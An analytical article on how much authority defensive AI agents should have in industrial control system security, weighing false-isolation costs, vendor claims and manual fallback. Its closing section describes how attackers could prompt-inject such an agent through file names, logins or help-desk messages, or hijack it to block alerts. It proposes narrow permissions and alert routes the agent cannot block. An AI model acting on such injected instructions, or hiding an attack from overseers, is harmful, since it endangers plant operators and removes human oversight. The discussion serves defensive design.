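However, detection often takes longer than approval. In the SANS survey covered by Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), industrial organisations detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours. For the rest, saving 45 minutes would have made little difference. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) describes a study of past incidents in which the preparatory phase averaged 185 days. AI may shorten that phase, but an agent that only reads logs and ranks alerts could still be useful in the time that remains.

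Fast attacks are older than AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program from 2003 that doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the number would have grown more than a hundredfold during a one-minute wait for approval. MalwareTech argues that defences against such attacks do not require AI. The need for speed is therefore a reason to automate the response, but not necessarily with a language model, since a firewall can apply a fixed rule much faster than a model can compose an answer.

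AI may contribute more to the slower work of preparing those rules. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint gives the example of a control system with only 12 copies in the world. Developing protection for so few machines used to be hard to justify, but he says AI agents make it practical.

### Proposals from the OT Cyber Coalition and Booz Allen

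On 17 November 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to the US Congress and administration. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security community. The recommendations cover basic security, AI-enabled defences for operational technology, and resilience during disruption.

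The IT Nerd reports that the coalition wants AI developers, government agencies and infrastructure operators to cooperate more closely on AI. It also wants US policy on AI security to make resilience, the ability to keep operating, a central aim. Its other requests are protection for equipment that operators cannot patch and more money for underfunded operators.

Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded the coalition in 2022. All five sell OT security products, so they stand to gain if governments pay for more OT security. The advice may still be right, but a small utility might get more from spending the same money on spare controllers and staff training. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations are good but 15 or 20 years late, and that operators cannot isolate some old systems without serious operational problems.

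In Booz Allen's proposal, Medairy and Turner divide responses into three tiers by risk. Software carries out low-risk actions on its own, such as quarantining a suspicious file. One person must confirm medium-risk actions, such as revoking credentials. People make the high-risk decisions, following a plan with triggers agreed beforehand.

Booz Allen has drawn these lines differently elsewhere, so operators cannot treat the tiers as settled practice. Its March 2026 report, as summarised by ExecutiveBiz, recommended automatically revoking suspicious access within set thresholds and automatically isolating compromised systems. Booz Allen also sells the automation it recommends. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) lists a forthcoming product called Responder, which would contain and remove threats autonomously.

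Medairy and Turner (2026) acknowledge in *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* that speed is valuable only if detection is accurate, and that detection at most organisations "isn't reliable enough". This weakens the case for automatic isolation until detection improves.

### What each action could break

Booz Allen's tiers come from office security, and an action that is low-risk in an office may be riskier in a plant. For example, an agent might quarantine a program that engineers need to restart a controller. The authority suggested below for agents therefore depends on how each mistake could affect the industrial process.

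| Action | What a mistake could break | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts | Staff may overlook a real attack near the bottom of the list | Read and advise |
| Block one remote session | A vendor's engineer may lose the connection halfway through an update | Act within fixed limits |
| Quarantine a file | An operator screen or engineering workstation may stop working | Act on approval on plant machines |
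| Revoke an account | A whole shift may be locked out if it shares the account | Act on approval, with no power over emergency accounts |
| Cut links to the office, vendors and internet | Remote support and cloud services stop | Act within fixed limits, after a rehearsal |
| Isolate a controller | Operators can no longer see or command it, and other controllers lose its readings | Draft only, and a person carries out a prepared plan |

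Isolating a controller is hazardous because others may depend on it. Suppose one PLC measures the level in a tank and another runs the pump that fills it. If an agent isolates the first PLC when the tank is 60% full, the second may keep using that reading and leave the pump running. If the level rises by two percentage points a minute, the tank overflows after 20 minutes. Well-designed logic would detect that the readings had stopped and shut off the pump, but engineers have to check this for every controller before they let software isolate any of them. The experts Alspach interviewed also want OT staff to have a central role in such decisions.

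Blocking one remote session is safer but still needs limits. The agent should not interrupt a session while an engineer is loading controller software, unless the controller can return to its previous version. The plant could reduce this problem by having engineers announce such work in advance.

### How often an agent would isolate a healthy controller

Suppose monitoring software examines 50,000 harmless events a day, such as logins and commands, and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack. Few detectors are that accurate, but it would still raise a false alarm every two days:

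50,000 × 365 / 100,000 = 182.5 a year

An agent that isolated a controller after every alarm would do so wrongly about 180 times a year at this one plant. By comparison, the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

A broader count of attacks does not change the result much. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that 34% of organisations in the SANS survey had at least one incident in a year. If the plant can expect 0.34 incidents a year and the agent catches all of them, it makes about 540 false isolations for each real incident. If each false isolation stops production for an hour, the agent has to prevent about 540 hours of downtime per real incident, or about three weeks, to break even.

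The answer changes if the agent is allowed to cut only outside connections. Fewer events can trigger a cut, and the plant can keep producing after a mistaken one. Suppose 2,000 of the daily events involve outside connections, and each mistaken cut costs $500 in staff time. The cost of an hour of lost production in the table is $288,563, the mean from the Palo Alto Networks survey.

| What the agent may do | False trips a year | Cost of each | Cost a year |
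|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a controller after any alarm | 182.5 | $288,563 | About $53 million |
| Isolate a controller only if a second check agrees | 3.65 | $288,563 | About $1.1 million |
| Cut outside connections only | 7.3 | $500 | $3,650 |

The second row assumes that the second check wrongly confirms one false alarm in 50. To do so, it needs different evidence from the first check, such as a change to a controller's program that does not appear in the maintenance schedule. Two tools that read the same log will often make the same mistake.

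Over 70% of attacks on OT start in office networks, according to the background findings in *Industrial networks continue to leak*. If the agent could therefore interrupt 70% of the plant's incidents, it would make about 31 false cuts for each useful one. Those false cuts would cost about $15,000 in total, and preventing just over three minutes of downtime would cover that cost.

Cutting outside connections does not stop every attack. Help Net Security reports that 24% of respondents to a separate SANS survey on AI threats named compromised removable media as a way in, and a program on a USB drive can run without an outside link. An attacker's agent that relies on a cloud model would lose contact with it, but any program the agent had already installed could keep running. Which connections count as "outside" also needs careful definition. The link between an unstaffed compressor station and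 its control centre leaves the site, but cutting it would prevent the gas controllers from monitoring or commanding the station.

### Trials and current use

PacketViper, which sells network defences, has published one of the few trials of automatic containment in operational technology. *Full Stack AMTD Contains Autonomous AI-Augmented Red Team Agents* (2026) reports four runs in which AI-assisted attackers targeted power, water, fuel and ventilation systems. PacketViper's product blocked unauthorised commands in less than two milliseconds and isolated the attackers' tools across the network in an average of four minutes and 12 seconds. The company claims that the product stopped all four attacks and blocked no legitimate traffic.

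These figures warrant caution. Less than three weeks earlier, PacketViper's *Full Stack AMTD Delivers Zero-Dwell Containment of Automated Attacks* (2026) reported four runs against ordinary attack scripts, with the same average time, to the second, and the same 99% reduction in alerts. Two separate trials would be unlikely to match so closely. Even if the results are correct, four successes in four runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

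The claim of no false alarms is hard to assess because the company does not state how much legitimate traffic it tested. A test of about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms would show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000. The plant in the example could collect that many events in six days by having the agent record what it would have done, without permission to act. Showing that false trips would occur less than once a year would take about three years.

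According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen claims that its counter-AI measures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%, but this figure also comes from the company's own tests. The clearest success outside a test is still at the Polish heating plant, where security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. Such software stops a program on one computer, a much narrower power than isolating a controller.

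Surveys suggest that many organisations use AI to respond to attacks, but they do not measure how much authority the AI has. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* reports that 36% of surveyed organisations in British critical infrastructure said they used AI to automate incident response. Bridewell sells security services, and its survey covers office systems as well as OT. For OT alone, Nozomi Networks puts AI use in incident response and triage at 22.2%, though this may mean only sorting alerts.

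### Manual operation as the fallback

A plant may have to run by hand whether or not its AI agent needs approval to isolate controllers. An attacker may disable SCADA before approval comes, but if the agent isolates the controllers in time, operators still lose central control of them.

Few plants are ready for prolonged manual operation. In the SANS survey, 15% of practitioners said they could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours, and another 34% said they could partly do so. The OT Cyber Coalition cites the 15% figure in its case for resilience.

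Security chiefs are more confident. In a smaller SANS sample, all of them expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of office IT, though 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. They were asked about a less severe failure, which may explain part of the difference. The staff who would run the plant manually are the most likely to know whether the plan works, but Help Net Security also reports that only 58% of these leaders' OT exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to take part, compared with 83% for office security teams.

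Frequent automatic isolation would demand a lot of those people. If staff need two hours to clear each of the 182.5 false isolations, some part of the plant runs by hand for 365 hours a year. Recovery can take much longer after a real attack. Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026) quotes Shankar Somasundaram of the device security company Asimily. He has seen plants restore a controller from a backup when nobody could confirm that its settings were still correct, because the engineer who understood them had left. He adds that a plant may wait two weeks for the manufacturer's specialist.

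Operators can base an agent's permissions on what their staff have rehearsed. If staff can run the pumps by hand for six hours but need ten to restore a controller, the agent should not have permission to isolate that controller. Cutting only outside connections requires much less manual work, because SCADA and the PLCs keep running. Rehearsals require overtime and sometimes interrupt production, but they seem worthwhile. In the SANS survey, 46% of organisations that tested their plans at least annually and fully included OT in them expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and better-run companies may both test more and recover faster.

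### The defensive agent as a target

An agent that can isolate any controller is useful to an attacker who takes it over. Medairy and Turner accept that AI agents give attackers more to target, and want the same strict access rules for agents as for people. A defensive agent is also unusually exposed to prompt injection because it must read material that intruders have produced, such as file names, login attempts and messages to the help desk.

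An attacker may not need to take control of the agent. If the agent is designed to isolate systems after 20 failed logins, anyone who can attempt 20 logins can stop part of the plant. An attacker could also cause false alarms until staff switched the agent off, then begin the real attack.

Faulty updates could do similar damage without an attacker. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If one vendor's agent could isolate controllers at 500 plants, a bad update could interrupt all of them at once. Operators could install updates at a few sites first, but the other sites would wait longer for protection against new attacks.

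This objection is strong when an agent has broad permissions but much weaker when its permissions are narrow. An operator can let the agent ask a policy gate to close any of five listed outside links, without letting it open a link, change a firewall rule or delete an alert. A hijacker could then interrupt remote support but could not use the agent to let anyone in. The gate could also limit the agent to a few closures a day. Staff need a separate way to revoke the agent's credentials, and serious alerts should reach the control room by a route the agent cannot block, in case a hijacker uses the agent to hide an attack.

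These limits could give an attacker already inside the plant time to move from one controller to another while the agent waits for a person to approve isolation. Fixed segmentation can slow that movement without giving the agent more authority, so a plant with good segmentation has less need for automatic isolation. For a plant that cannot yet segment its network, closing the outside links automatically is a reasonable first step, provided that staff have practised working without them.
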